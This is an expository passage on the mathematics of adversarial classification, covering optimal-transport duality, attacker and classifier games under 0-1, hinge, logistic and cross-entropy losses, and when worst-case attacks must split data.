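V(ρ) = inf_{λ≥0} { λρ + Σᵢ ∫ sup_z [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − λcᵢ(x,z)] dμᵢ(x) }.

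One direction is easy. If a plan γ has a total cost of at most ρ, then for every λ ≥ 0,

Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(h(z)) dγᵢ ≤ λρ + Σᵢ ∫ [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − λcᵢ(x,z)] dγᵢ,

because the right side adds λ times the unspent budget. The pointwise bound then applies to the last integral, so V(ρ) is at most the right side of the duality formula.

For the other direction, Zhang and colleagues use the concavity of V, which holds because plans can be mixed. If one plan fits the budget ρ₁ and another fits ρ₂, their half-and-half mixture fits the budget halfway between, and its expected loss is the average of the two. When V is finite, its graph has a tangent line at each ρ > 0 that never falls below the graph. A tangent line of slope λ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of V(ρ) − λρ, which is the value of the penalised attack with penalty λ. V(ρ) is therefore the minimum over λ of λρ plus that value, and the penalised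 attack splits into pointwise problems.

Earlier proofs needed more assumptions. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) assumes a lower semicontinuous cost and an upper semicontinuous loss, and approximates the space by compact subsets. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) uses costs of the form d^p with p ≥ 1 and constructs nearly optimal attacks from the optimality conditions for λ. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds for every ρ > 0 exactly when one can interchange the supremum and the integral for every λ > 0. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) includes a duality theorem for several average budgets at once, each with its own lower semicontinuous cost.

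The formula can fail when the budget ρ is 0. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the data are at 0, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and the attack cost is the distance moved. Any positive budget lets the attacker move all the data a tiny distance and raise the loss to 1. With no budget, the loss is 0, but the right side of the formula is still 1.

### Where a map falls short

In the earlier example, all the data are at 0 and the loss is 1 at every z ≥ 1. With an average budget of ½, the attacker can move half of the mass to 1 at a total cost of ½, so the risk is ½. A map has to send all of the mass to a single point. The budget keeps that point within ½ of 0, where the loss is 0, so every map within the budget has a risk of 0.

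The duality formula correctly gives ½. For a multiplier λ, the pointwise worst-case value is the larger of 0, from not moving, and 1 − λ, from moving to 1.

| λ | Best destination | Pointwise payoff | λ/2 + payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Below λ = 1, the attacker does best by moving everything, which would cost twice the budget. Above λ = 1, it does best by moving nothing. The minimum is at λ = 1, where the two destinations tie. In a penalised attack, the attacker could choose either one. Under the average budget, the total cost must be exactly ½, and because all the data is at one point, the attacker can achieve this only by splitting the mass there between the two destinations.

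The shortfall is usually much smaller for a large data set. Gao and Kleywegt prove that with N equally weighted data points, if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one data point between two destinations. For the 0-1 loss, they find it with a greedy procedure. Suppose four correctly classified points are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 away from the nearest error, and the average budget is 0.15, or 0.6 in total distance. The attacker uses 0.4 to move the two nearest points and the remaining 0.2 to move half of the third point's mass. The error rate is (1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 0.625, whereas the best map achieves 0.5. The optimal multiplier is λ = 2.5, at which the penalty for moving the third point equals the resulting increase in its loss, 1.

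Sending all of the split point to the nearer of its two destinations turns such an attack into one that moves each data point to a single place. This doesn't raise the total cost, and it lowers the expected 0-1 loss by at most 1/N, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 points. The example with all the data at 0 is the extreme case N = 1.

Splitting is also unnecessary when the loss is concave in the input, the cost is convex in the destination and the space is convex. An attacker who would split the mass at an input between two places can send it all to their average position, where the loss is at least as high as the average loss and the cost is no higher than the average cost. Gao and Kleywegt use this to show that maps come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. This result seldom applies to classifiers, since even the hinge loss of a linear score is convex in the input.

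An average budget doesn't limit how far any single input can move, so on an unbounded space the attacker may have no best plan. Suppose all the data sit at 1 with label +1, the score is h(z) = 4z − 2, and the attack cost is the distance moved. Moving an input by a distance D ≥ ¼ causes a loss of 4D − 1. With an average budget of 0.1, the attacker can move a tenth of the data by 1 for an expected loss of 0.3, or a hundredth by 10 for 0.39. Moving smaller fractions of the data farther brings the expected loss closer to its supremum of 0.4, but no plan reaches it. If the loss grew with the square of the distance, the same strategy could make the expected loss arbitrarily large for any positive budget. Gao and Kleywegt therefore compare the growth of the loss with that of d^p and recommend choosing p large enough to keep the worst-case expected loss finite.

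### A limit on every move

A hard budget limits each input separately, so a map that follows one permitted map on some inputs and another on the rest is also permitted. In the example with the data at 0, no plan or map can reach an error when the limit ε is ½. When ε is 1, a map can move all the mass to an error. There is no value of ε at which the attacker can move some of the mass to an error but not all of it.

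This limit defines a ball in the *∞-Wasserstein distance*. The distance between two distributions is the infimum, over all plans that turn one into the other, of the largest distance that any mass moves, ignoring sets of mass zero. Meunier and colleagues describe the same set of attacks with the hard-budget cost. The total cost of a plan is then 0 or infinite, so an average budget of 0 permits the same attacks as a budget of 100. They proved the pointwise formula separately for this case because Blanchet and Murthy had not covered infinite costs.

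Whether the limit is strict matters more for a limit on every move than for an average budget. V is concave, so if it is finite, it is continuous for ρ > 0, and replacing "at most ρ" with "less than ρ" doesn't change it. But the worst-case loss under a limit on every move can jump as the limit changes, as the two-point example showed for the optimal risk.

Zhang and colleagues give a more surprising counterexample, in which no permitted move causes any loss, yet a distribution with loss 1 counts as within the limit. The data is uniform on the left edge of a unit square, the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere, and the limit is 101. A purely horizontal move costs 101 plus the distance moved, so crossing the square costs 102. Any move that changes the height costs 100 plus the horizontal and vertical distances, so crossing with a tiny change of height costs just over 101. No input can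 reach the right edge within the limit, so the pointwise definition gives a risk of 0. However, the attacker can move the whole left edge to the right edge by swapping the heights of neighbouring short segments, and the largest cost approaches 101 as the segments shrink. The infimum of the largest cost over all plans is therefore 101, which is within the limit, so the distribution-based definition gives a risk of 1.

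The cost in this example isn't lower semicontinuous. As the change in height shrinks to zero, the cost of crossing tends to 101, but at zero it is 102. For a finite continuous cost on a complete separable metric space, Zhang and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree.

The penalty can also be λ times the largest cost of any move. This penalty isn't a sum over data points, but one can still compute the attacker's optimal value by solving the pointwise problems under each limit on the cost of a move, subtracting λ times that limit, and taking the largest result over all limits.

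### How the shape of the cost changes the game

Costs that meet all the assumptions can still produce very different attacks. Carlier and Sylvestre compared the costs d^r for r = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 on a circle of circumference 1, with each of the two labels distributed uniformly over its own half. They used the logistic loss, a grid of 1,000 points and a smooth approximation of the maximum over destinations, with smoothing parameter 0.01. All five costs are continuous, which also helps guarantee a continuous best classifier.

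As r increased, the optimal scores moved closer to zero and the two altered distributions became more alike. Carlier and Sylvestre attribute this to the lower cost of moving inputs. Distances on the circle never exceed ½, so raising them to a higher power makes them smaller. Moving an input by a quarter of the circle costs 0.5 at r = 0.5, 0.25 at r = 1 and about 0.03 at r = 2.5. Increasing r therefore changes both the attacker's overall strength and the shape of the cost. On a circle of circumference 10, moves longer than 1 would cost more as r increased. The smoothing may also contribute, because it spreads the attack over destinations whose payoffs differ by little more than 0.01. At r = 2.5, every move shorter than about 0.16 costs less than 0.01.

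The exponent r also determines which moves benefit the attacker, whatever the scale. When r is above 1, a small step has almost no cost relative to its length, so the attacker moves every input at which the loss has a nonzero slope. At r = 1, a small step helps only if the slope exceeds the cost per unit distance. When r is below 1, short moves have a high cost per unit distance. With the cost √d and a loss that changes by at most 4 per unit, no move shorter than 1/16 can raise the loss by more than the cost of the move, so the attacker either leaves an input alone or moves it at least that far. In the experiment, the optimal attack for the square-root cost had a visible cusp.

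In another experiment, Carlier and Sylvestre set the cost to 0 up to a distance of 0.1 and to 1 beyond it. This cost is discontinuous but lower semicontinuous. They divided the circle into intervals with alternating labels and increased the number of intervals from 2 to 10. With 10 intervals, each is 0.1 long, so the attacker can shift one class exactly onto the other at zero cost, and the classifier can't tell them apart.

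### Text, programs and changes to the true label

The last experiment shows a limitation of the rule about labels. The attacker can move an input with label +1 into an interval that originally held only label −1, and the game then counts the answer −1 as an error. An infinite cost for relabelling prevents the attacker from changing the label, but it doesn't ensure that the label still describes the altered input. The same problem arises if an attacker redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8 and the game still expects the answer 3.

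One could make the cost infinite for every destination whose true label differs from i. This cost depends on the label, which the framework of Carlier and Sylvestre allows, whereas García Trillos and colleagues use the same cost for all labels. It can also fail to be lower semicontinuous. Suppose that on the interval [−1,1] the true label is −1 below 0 and +1 from 0 upwards, and that an attacker can move an input with label −1 for free as long as its true label stays the same. With the score h(z) = z and the logistic loss, the attacker wants to move the input as close to 0 as possible. The loss approaches log 2 but never reaches it, because 0 has the other label. The interval can't be divided into two disjoint non-empty closed sets, so at least one label has this problem wherever the boundary lies. Allowing inputs with either label to be moved to the boundary point solves it.

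Edits to text avoid these difficulties. There are only finitely many strings of a given maximum length over a finite alphabet. On a finite set with the usual edit distance, every cost is lower semicontinuous and a best destination always exists. An open ball is also a closed ball of smaller radius, since fewer than four edits means at most three. Finding the best destination can still require a large search. In a text of 100 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, there are 2,500 ways to change one letter and about 3.1 million ways to change exactly two.

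The pointwise reduction also covers edits to a malicious program that must keep working, if the cost is infinite for every version that no longer runs. Such a cost need not be symmetric, because adding unused code may leave the program working where deleting code would break it. García Trillos and colleagues assume a symmetric cost, but the pointwise reduction doesn't need one, and Gao and Kleywegt note that many of their results also hold without symmetry. The reduction doesn't cover an attacker who has to make the same edit to every file, or who has a fixed amount of time for all of them.

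| Assumption | What it secures for a known classifier | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The cost adds up over the data | One separate problem per input | With an average budget of ½, splitting gives a risk of ½ and every map gives 0 |
| Lower semicontinuity | A best destination exists | With an open ball, the loss approaches 1.8 but never reaches it |
| Compactness or coercivity | A best destination exists | With the cost min(z, 0.1), the payoff approaches 0.9 but never reaches it |
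| Staying put is free | The payoff is at least the ordinary risk | If every option costs 0.2, no plan fits an average budget of 0.1 |
| Relabelling has infinite cost | Label frequencies stay fixed | With free relabelling, every hard classifier has an error rate of 1 |

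## When does it not matter who moves first?

Against a known classifier, the attacker can solve a separate problem for each input. Similarly, when the classifier is chosen second, the altered data is already known, so we can pick the best score at each point separately. This gives a formula for the lower value that we can compare with the upper value. For convex losses, the two values are equal whenever X is compact and the attack costs are lower semicontinuous.

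### The classifier's reply to a committed attack

Fix an attack plan for each label, and let ν₁ and ν₋₁ be the resulting distributions of altered inputs. Write ν̄ = ν₁ + ν₋₁ for all the altered data together, and α(z) for the share of it at z that has label +1. A score t at z has an expected loss of αℓ₁(t) + (1 − α)ℓ₋₁(t), so the classifier can do no better there than

Φ(α) = inf_t { αℓ₁(t) + (1 − α)ℓ₋₁(t) }.

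Carlier and Sylvestre prove that a continuous score can come arbitrarily close to this bound at almost all the altered data at once:

inf_h Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(h(z)) dνᵢ(z) = ∫ Φ(α(z)) dν̄(z).

For the 0-1 loss, Φ(α) is the smaller of α and 1 − α, as in the game without an attacker. For the hinge loss, the expected loss between t = −1 and t = 1 is 1 + (1 − 2α)t. This is linear in t, so its minimum is the smaller of its values at the two ends, 2α and 2(1 − α), and scores outside that range give no lower loss. For the logistic loss, the derivative of the expected loss is zero at t = log(α/(1 − α)), where the expected loss equals the binary entropy.

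| Loss | Φ(α) | Φ(0.5) | Φ(0.8) | Best score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | min(α, 1 − α) | 0.5 | 0.2 | any positive score |
| hinge | 2 min(α, 1 − α) | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| logistic | −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

All three functions are zero when only one label is present and largest when the labels are evenly mixed. An attacker who commits first therefore tries to mix the labels, as far as the transport costs allow. With Tᵢ(μᵢ,νᵢ) for the optimal transport cost,

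lower value = sup over ν₁, ν₋₁ of { ∫ Φ(α) dν̄ − Σᵢ Tᵢ(μᵢ,νᵢ) }.

The difficulty in proving the formula for the classifier's reply is that h must be continuous, while the best score may jump. Suppose the altered data is uniform on [0,1], with label −1 on the left half and label +1 on the right. Under the hinge loss, a score of −1 on the left and +1 on the right has zero loss. A continuous score can climb from −1 to 1 over an interval of width δ around the midpoint, which leaves a loss of δ/2. This loss goes to zero as δ shrinks, so the infimum over continuous scores is zero, although no continuous score attains it.

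*Lusin's theorem* gives such a ramp in general. For any measurable function and any δ > 0, there is a continuous function that agrees with it except on a set of mass at most δ. The best score can be infinite, as it is for the logistic loss at α = 1, so Carlier and Sylvestre first restrict the scores to [−M,M]. They also add a small term t²/(2M⁴) to the loss, which makes the best score unique and continuous in α. Lusin's theorem then gives a continuous h in the same range, and the mismatch adds at most δ times the largest value of ℓ₁ + ℓ₋₁ on [−M,M]. Letting δ go to 0 and then M to infinity gives the formula. The argument is easier for the 0-1 loss, because the scores −1 and 1 suffice and the mismatch adds at most δ.

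### A game with two points

In this example, the space contains only two points, a and b. Half of the data is at a with label +1, and the other half is at b with label −1. Moving an input between the points has a cost of ½. A committed attacker moves a mass m from a to b and a mass n from b to a.

Under the 0-1 loss, as long as m + n is at most ½, the moved data is the minority wherever it lands, so the classifier errs on exactly that data. The payoff is then (m + n) − (m + n)/2, which is largest at m + n = ½, where it equals ¼. Moving more data increases the penalty and makes the labels easier to tell apart again, so the lower value is ¼.

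A hard classifier that moves first does worse. If it labels both points correctly, the attacker moves everything and gains 1 at a cost of ½. If it gives both points the same label, it errs on half of the data without any attack. The upper value is therefore ½.

For the hinge loss, the same committed attack has a payoff of 1 − ¼ = ¾. A classifier that moves first can limit the attacker to this value by using the scores h(a) = ¼ and h(b) = −¼. An input at a has a loss of ¾ if it stays and 1¼ if it moves, but the attacker's penalty for moving it is ½, so the attacker gets ¾ either way. The same is true at b.

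| Loss | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| hinge | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| logistic | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the earlier three-point example, the gap arose because only two scores were available. With the 0-1 loss, there is still a gap here even though every score function is available.

For the hinge loss, a few lines of algebra show that no score does better than ¾. Let φ₁ and φ₋₁ be the attacker's best payoffs per unit of mass at a and at b. Each must be at least what the attacker gets from staying and from moving:

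- φ₁ ≥ 1 − h(a)
- φ₁ + ½ ≥ 1 − h(b)
- φ₋₁ ≥ 1 + h(b)
- φ₋₁ + ½ ≥ 1 + h(a)

Multiplying each inequality by ¼ and adding the results cancels the scores and leaves ½φ₁ + ½φ₋₁ ≥ ¾, where the left side is the attacker's total payoff. The four multipliers define an attack plan in which a quarter of the data stays at a, a quarter moves from a to b, a quarter stays at b, and a quarter moves from b to a. This plan is also an optimal committed attack.

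### The proof of strong duality

Carlier and Sylvestre's proof does the same with infinitely many inequalities. It starts from the earlier formulation without an inner maximum: minimise Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ over h, φ₁ and φ₋₁ subject to

φᵢ(x) + cᵢ(x,z) ≥ ℓᵢ(h(z)) for all x, z and i.

The proof requires φᵢ to be continuous, but the pointwise maximum that solves the problem for a given h is only upper semicontinuous. We can approximate it from above by the continuous functions φᵢⁿ(x) = max_y [φᵢ(y) − n·d(x,y)], which decrease to φᵢ as n grows, so their integrals converge to the integral of φᵢ. The infimum over continuous functions therefore still equals the upper value.

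Next, attach a multiplier to each constraint. There is one constraint for each pair (x,z) and each label, so the multipliers form a nonnegative measure γᵢ on pairs. The objective with the multipliers included is

Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ + Σᵢ ∫ [ℓᵢ(h(z)) − cᵢ(x,z) − φᵢ(x)] dγᵢ(x,z).

Suppose we choose γ to maximise this expression after h and φ are fixed. If every constraint holds, the bracket is never positive, so γ = 0 is optimal and only the original objective remains. If a constraint fails at some pair, increasing γ's mass there drives the expression to infinity. Minimising over h and φ afterwards gives the upper value.

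If we reverse the order, we fix γ first. The function φᵢ appears only in the difference ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ − ∫ φᵢ(x) dγᵢ(x,z). Unless this difference is zero for every continuous φᵢ, scaling φᵢ drives it to minus infinity. The difference is zero for every such φᵢ exactly when the first marginal of γᵢ is μᵢ, which is the definition of an attack plan. For such a γ, the φ terms vanish and the payoff J(h,γ) remains. Minimising over h and then maximising over γ gives the lower value.

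The *Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem*, an infinite-dimensional relative of duality for linear programmes, justifies the reversal. If two convex functionals on a normed space are both finite at some point and one of them is continuous there, the infimum of their sum equals the supremum of a dual problem over continuous linear functionals, and some linear functional attains that supremum. In the game, one convex functional is the linear objective, and the other is 0 where the constraints hold and infinite elsewhere.

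The continuity condition requires functions that satisfy every constraint by a positive margin. The constant functions h = 0 and φᵢ = ℓᵢ(0) + 1 do this because the two sides of each constraint differ by at least 1, so small uniform changes can't reverse the inequality. The theorem therefore applies, so the upper and lower values are equal.

### What convexity and compactness contribute

The theorem requires the set of permitted choices of (h, φ₁, φ₋₁) to be convex, which convex losses ensure. The 0-1 loss is not convex, and the two-point game has a gap as a result. A classifier that outputs +1 with probability ¾ at a and ¼ at b would close the gap. It errs with probability ¼ on an input that stays and ¾ on one that moves, but moving subtracts ½ from the attacker's gain, so the attacker gets ¼ in both cases. The expected error is linear in these probabilities and therefore convex. Meunier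 and colleagues use randomisation to remove the gap when the classifier must draw its scores from a limited family.

Compactness ensures that the multipliers are measures. On a compact space X, the Riesz representation theorem says that every continuous linear functional on C(X), the space of continuous functions, is integration against a finite signed measure. On an unbounded space, the bounded continuous functions admit other functionals, including some that depend only on a function's behaviour at infinity, and these don't correspond to attack plans. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that using only functions that vanish at infinity doesn't avoid the problem, because the losses of the two labels would both have to vanish far away, but their weighted average can't fall below Φ.

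Compactness also explains why the attacker has an optimal committed attack. The argument that gave a best destination for one input also works for whole plans. The set of plans is compact under weak convergence, in which the integral of every continuous function converges, and J(h,γ) is upper semicontinuous in γ for each continuous h. An infimum of upper semicontinuous functions is also upper semicontinuous, so inf_h J(h,γ) attains its maximum over the set of plans. The classifier has no such guarantee, because a sequence of increasingly steep ramps has no continuous limit.

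### How to recognise an optimal pair

For any score h and attack plan γ,

sup_γ′ J(h,γ′) − inf_h′ J(h′,γ) = [sup_γ′ J(h,γ′) − J(h,γ)] + [J(h,γ) − inf_h′ J(h′,γ)].

The two brackets are the amounts that the attacker and the classifier could gain by switching to a best reply, so neither is negative. Under strong duality, the left side is zero exactly when h is optimal for a classifier that moves first and γ is optimal for an attacker that moves first. A pair is therefore optimal exactly when:

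- γᵢ puts all its mass on pairs (x,z) where z is a best destination for x;
- h(z) minimises αℓ₁(t) + (1 − α)ℓ₋₁(t) over t at almost every z where altered data lands.

It also follows that any optimal h and any optimal γ are best replies to each other, even if each problem has several solutions.

Carlier and Sylvestre express the condition on γ in the language of optimal transport: ℓᵢ∘h, the loss as a function of the destination, is a *Kantorovich potential* between μᵢ and νᵢ. The term comes from a dual formula for the transport cost,

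Tᵢ(μᵢ,νᵢ) = sup_ψ { ∫ ψ dνᵢ − ∫ max_z [ψ(z) − cᵢ(x,z)] dμᵢ(x) }.

We can interpret ψ(z) as the price of goods delivered to z, and cᵢ(x,z) as the cost of shipping them from x. The last integral is then the largest total profit shippers can make when each chooses where to send its goods. A Kantorovich potential is a price function that attains the supremum. At those prices, the cheapest way of turning μᵢ into νᵢ also gives every shipper its highest possible profit. In the classification game, the losses correspond to the prices.

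The two-point game with logistic loss illustrates both conditions. The optimal scores are h(a) = ½ and h(b) = −½. An input with label +1 has a loss of 0.474 at a and 0.974 at b. The difference equals the cost of the move, so staying and moving are equally good for the attacker. The condition on h determines how much data the attacker moves. A score of ½ is optimal only where α/(1 − α) = e^½, which means 62.2% of the altered data there has label +1. To produce this mixture at a and the reverse mixture at b, the attacker must move 37.8% of each class.

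Carlier and Sylvestre consider continuous costs and losses that grow without bound as a score becomes more wrong. They show that if ℓ₁ is strictly decreasing and ℓ₋₁ strictly increasing, as for the logistic loss, an optimal committed attack leaves no region with only one label, however high the cost of attacking. In a region with only label +1, h would have to minimise ℓ₁, which has no minimum. In the two-point game with the logistic loss, the attacker still moves about 0.0045% of each class when a move costs 10. With the hinge loss, which reaches its minimum at a score of 1, the attacker moves nothing once the cost exceeds 2.

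If at least one of these strictly monotone losses is also strictly convex, all optimal classifiers agree wherever the altered data lies. With the hinge loss, optimal classifiers can disagree. In the two-point game with cost ½, any scores between −1 and 1 with h(a) − h(b) = ½ are optimal. The scores ¼ and −¼ label all the unaltered data correctly, while the scores 1 and ½ label every input +1 and so mislabel half of the unaltered data.

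### Hard budgets without convexity

The gap for the 0-1 loss in the two-point game depends on the penalty. For a hard budget, Frank and Niles-Weed prove strong duality without requiring the loss to be convex or the data to lie in a compact set. Their result allows any norm on ℝᵈ and any finite Borel measures for the classes. An earlier theorem by Pydi and Jog for the 0-1 loss required the class measures to have densities, which excludes every finite training set. Frank and Niles-Weed derive the losses for both labels from one function L, with ℓ₁(t) = L(t) and ℓ₋₁(t) = L(−t). They assume that L is nonnegative, nonincreasing and lower semicontinuous, and that L(t) tends to 0 as t grows.

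The classifier is a Borel function that may take infinite values. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) shows that finite scores give the same value if L is continuous. It also removes the density requirement from the theorem for the 0-1 loss.

Because L may not be convex, the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem doesn't apply to the original problem. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace the losses ℓ₁(h(z)) and ℓ₋₁(h(z)) with two free nonnegative functions u₁(z) and u₋₁(z), subject only to

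αu₁(z) + (1 − α)u₋₁(z) ≥ Φ(α) for every α between 0 and 1.

The losses of any score satisfy this constraint by the definition of Φ. The constraint is linear in u₁ and u₋₁, so the relaxed problem is convex, but it also permits pairs of losses that no score produces. Under the 0-1 loss, for instance, a nonzero score gives one label a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, but the relaxed problem also permits a loss of ½ for each, which are the expected losses of a random guess. The Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem gives strong duality for the relaxed problem when the data lies in a compact set. For other data, Frank and Niles-Weed discard everything outside a ball of radius n and let n grow.

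The proof must still show that the relaxation doesn't lower the classifier's optimal value. It starts with the exponential loss e^(−t), for which Φ(α) = 2√(α(1 − α)). For each α strictly between 0 and 1, only one pair of relaxed losses satisfies the constraint with equality at α, and that pair comes from the score ½ log(α/(1 − α)). An actual score therefore solves the relaxed problem for this loss.

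That solution yields a function α̂ that agrees with α wherever the altered data lands and is also defined at the other points the attacker could reach. An optimal attack moves each input with label +1 to a point in its ball where α̂ is lowest, and each input with label −1 to a point where α̂ is highest.

This description uses only the order of the values of α̂, so it also applies to every other permitted L. Let the score at z be the smallest minimiser of αL(t) + (1 − α)L(−t) at α = α̂(z). This score never decreases as α̂ increases, so the point with the lowest α̂ still has the highest loss for label +1. The attack optimal for the exponential loss is therefore a best reply to the new score, and the new score is a best reply to the attack. Both optimality conditions hold, so the relaxed problem again has an actual score as a solution.

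One committed attack is thus optimal for every loss in the class. This argument fails when attacks are penalized, because the attacker must then weigh the size of a gain in loss against the penalty. In the two-point game, the optimal attack moves half of the data under the hinge loss and 37.8% of it under the logistic loss. Strong duality can also fail. The loss L(t) = min(1, max(0, 1 − t)) meets all of Frank and Niles-Weed's conditions, but in that game its lower value is ¼ and its upper value is ½, the same as for the 0-1 loss.

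Frank and Niles-Weed offer their theorem as a possible explanation of *transfer attacks*, in which adversarial examples made for one neural network also fool another. An optimal committed attack is a best reply to every optimal classifier, so it depends on the data distribution rather than on a particular model. But the theorem is about exact minimisers over all Borel functions, and its extension to trained networks is a conjecture. Frank and Niles-Weed also leave open how to compute an optimal committed attack.

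Strong duality for a surrogate loss doesn't guarantee that minimising the surrogate also minimises the error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed give an example in their paper on consistency. Both labels have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius R, and ε = 2R, so the attacker can move any input to any point of the ball. The lowest possible error rate is ½. Suppose the score is 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker can then move every input to a point where the score has the wrong sign, so the error rate under attack is 1 for every n. But the surrogate risk under attack is L(−1/n), which tends to L(0) as n grows, and L(0) is the optimum for a convex loss. Frank and Niles-Weed prove, for continuous L, that minimising the surrogate risk under attack always minimises the error rate under attack if and only if Φ(½) < L(0). Every convex loss has Φ(½) = L(0), so no convex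 loss has this guarantee, even though convexity makes strong duality easy to prove.

### Several classes

With K classes, the classifier can output a vector v of label probabilities, and the altered data at a point has label proportions m₁, …, m_K. The classifier's pointwise problem becomes

Φ(m) = inf_v Σᵢ mᵢ ℓ(v,i).

For the 0-1 loss 1 − vᵢ, Φ(m) is 1 minus the largest proportion. For the *cross-entropy* loss −log vᵢ, Φ(m) is the entropy −Σᵢ mᵢ log mᵢ. With two classes and v₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss.

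García Trillos and García Trillos prove strong duality whenever the loss is convex in v and some v has a finite loss for every label. X can be any complete separable metric space, and the cost must be lower semicontinuous and either coercive or a capped version of a coercive cost. Up to a change of sign, they show that the upper value is the infimum of Σᵢ ∫ φᵢ dμᵢ over bounded continuous functions φᵢ that satisfy

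Σᵢ mᵢφᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Φ(m) − inf_z Σᵢ mᵢc(xᵢ,z)

for every set of labels, every choice of one data point xᵢ for each label in the set, and all proportions m on the set. The right side is the attacker's payoff from bringing those data points together at the best meeting point z in the proportions m. The classifier no longer appears. For a training set of N examples, the only unknowns are the N values of φ at the examples, and the problem is convex.

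For the cross-entropy under a hard budget, the constraints simplify further. Let ψᵢ(x) = e^(−φᵢ(x)), which we can interpret as the probability that the classifier guarantees to the true label i wherever the attacker moves x. The constraints become Σᵢ ψᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ 1 whenever the closed balls of radius ε around the points xᵢ share a point. The label probabilities at a shared point sum to 1, so the guarantees can't sum to more. Suppose the data is one cat picture with weight 0.8 and one dog picture with weight 0.2, and their balls overlap. The best guarantees are then 0.8 for the cat and 0.2 for the dog, and the adversarial risk is 0.50, the entropy of that mixture.

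The proof applies the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem to data with compact support and a bounded cost, extends the result to other data by approximation, and then handles an unbounded cost c by replacing it with min(c,N) and letting N grow. The multipliers describe groups of data points, at most one from each class, together with their proportions, and the attack moves each group to its lowest-cost meeting point. Convexity of the loss allows the minimum over v and the maximum over m to be swapped at each point z, where the minimax problem is finite-dimensional. Carlier and Sylvestre's proof uses convexity for a different purpose.

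García Trillos and García Trillos also write the value as a problem for the attacker when the loss depends only on the probability of the true label. For the cross-entropy, the value is

1 − inf over ν₁, …, ν_K and λ of { λ(X) + Σᵢ KL(νᵢ|λ) + Σᵢ T(μᵢ,νᵢ) },

where λ is a positive measure and KL(νᵢ|λ) = ∫ log(dνᵢ/dλ) dνᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They call this a *generalised barycentre problem*, because the attacker looks for one measure λ that is close to all the altered classes. For given νᵢ, the best λ is their sum, and substituting it gives the expected entropy minus the transport costs, which is the lower value again. For the 0-1 loss, the condition νᵢ ≤ λ replaces the divergence, which is the form that García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim had derived in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022).

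If optimal functions φᵢ exist, they yield a classifier. For the cross-entropy, this classifier gives label i at z a probability proportional to exp(−inf_x [c(x,z) + φᵢ(x)]), where x ranges over the support of class i. In the two-point game, φ is 0.474 at both points, and the formula gives label +1 a probability of 0.622 at a, which corresponds to the score ½. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that this classifier is optimal if it is a Borel function. A continuous cost guarantees that it is Borel, but a hard budget may not. García Trillos and colleagues also require the classifier to be Borel for the 0-1 loss.

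## Is the optimal attack still a map when the attacker moves first?

Against a known classifier, the attacker never needs to split the data at an input, because sending it all to one best destination does as well as any mixture. An attacker who commits first to a plan γ may need to split the data, because the classifier adapts to the plan and the attacker's payoff becomes inf_h J(h,γ). For each h, J is linear in γ, and an infimum of linear functions is concave, so the payoff of a mixture of two plans is at least the average of their payoffs and sometimes more.

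### An attack that has to split

Suppose label −1 has mass ½ at 0 and label +1 has mass ¼ at each of −2 and 2. The hard budget is 1, and the classifier may use any rule. Under the 0-1 loss, the best committed attack moves the mass at −2 to −1 and the mass at 2 to 1, and splits the mass at 0 equally between −1 and 1. Both labels then have mass ¼ at each of −1 and 1, so every classifier has an error rate of ½.

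A map has to send all the mass at 0 to one place. The points at −2 and 2 can't get closer to 0 than −1 and 1, so at most one of them can be moved to the same place as the mass from 0. If the masses from −2 and 0 are both moved to −1, that point holds mass ½ with label −1 and ¼ with label +1. The classifier predicts −1 there and +1 at the other outer point, so its error rate is ¼, the most that any map can force.

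A classifier that moves first has an error rate of ½ if it always answers −1, and it can't do better. If it answers +1 at −1 or at 1, the attacker moves the mass at 0 to that point. If it answers −1 at both, the attacker moves the outer points to them. Either way, the error rate is at least ½. Random answers don't help, because if the classifier answers +1 with probability p at −1 and q at 1, the attacker can cause an error of at least ½·max(p,q) from the middle point and ¼(1 − p) + ¼(1 − q) from the outer ones, for a total of at least ½. Strong duality therefore holds in this game if the attacker can use plans, but fails if it can use only maps.

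Every attack is a best reply to the classifier that always answers −1, including the map that sends 0 to −1. But that classifier is not a best reply to the map, because another classifier has a lower error rate against it, ¼. When several destinations tie, a best reply can use any of them, but an attacker who moves first has to use them in proportions that prevent any other classifier from having a lower error rate.

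Meunier and colleagues make the same point with their three-point example. If the attacker always moves 0 to +1 instead of splitting, the classifier can choose h₁ and lower its error rate from ¾ to ½. Penalties can also make splitting necessary. In the two-point game with the logistic loss, the best map moves all the data at one point to the other and has a payoff of log 2 − ¼ = 0.443. The optimal plan moves 37.8% of each class and has a payoff of 0.474.

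Every finite training set consists of such point masses, so *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) lets the attacker choose a probability distribution over the ball around each training example instead of a single altered input.

### Data without atoms

An *atom* is a single point with positive mass, such as 0 here. If we spread its mass evenly over the interval from −0.1 to 0.1, the attacker no longer needs to split the mass at any point. It sends the left half to −1 and the right half to 1. Every move stays within the budget, and the error rate is again ½.

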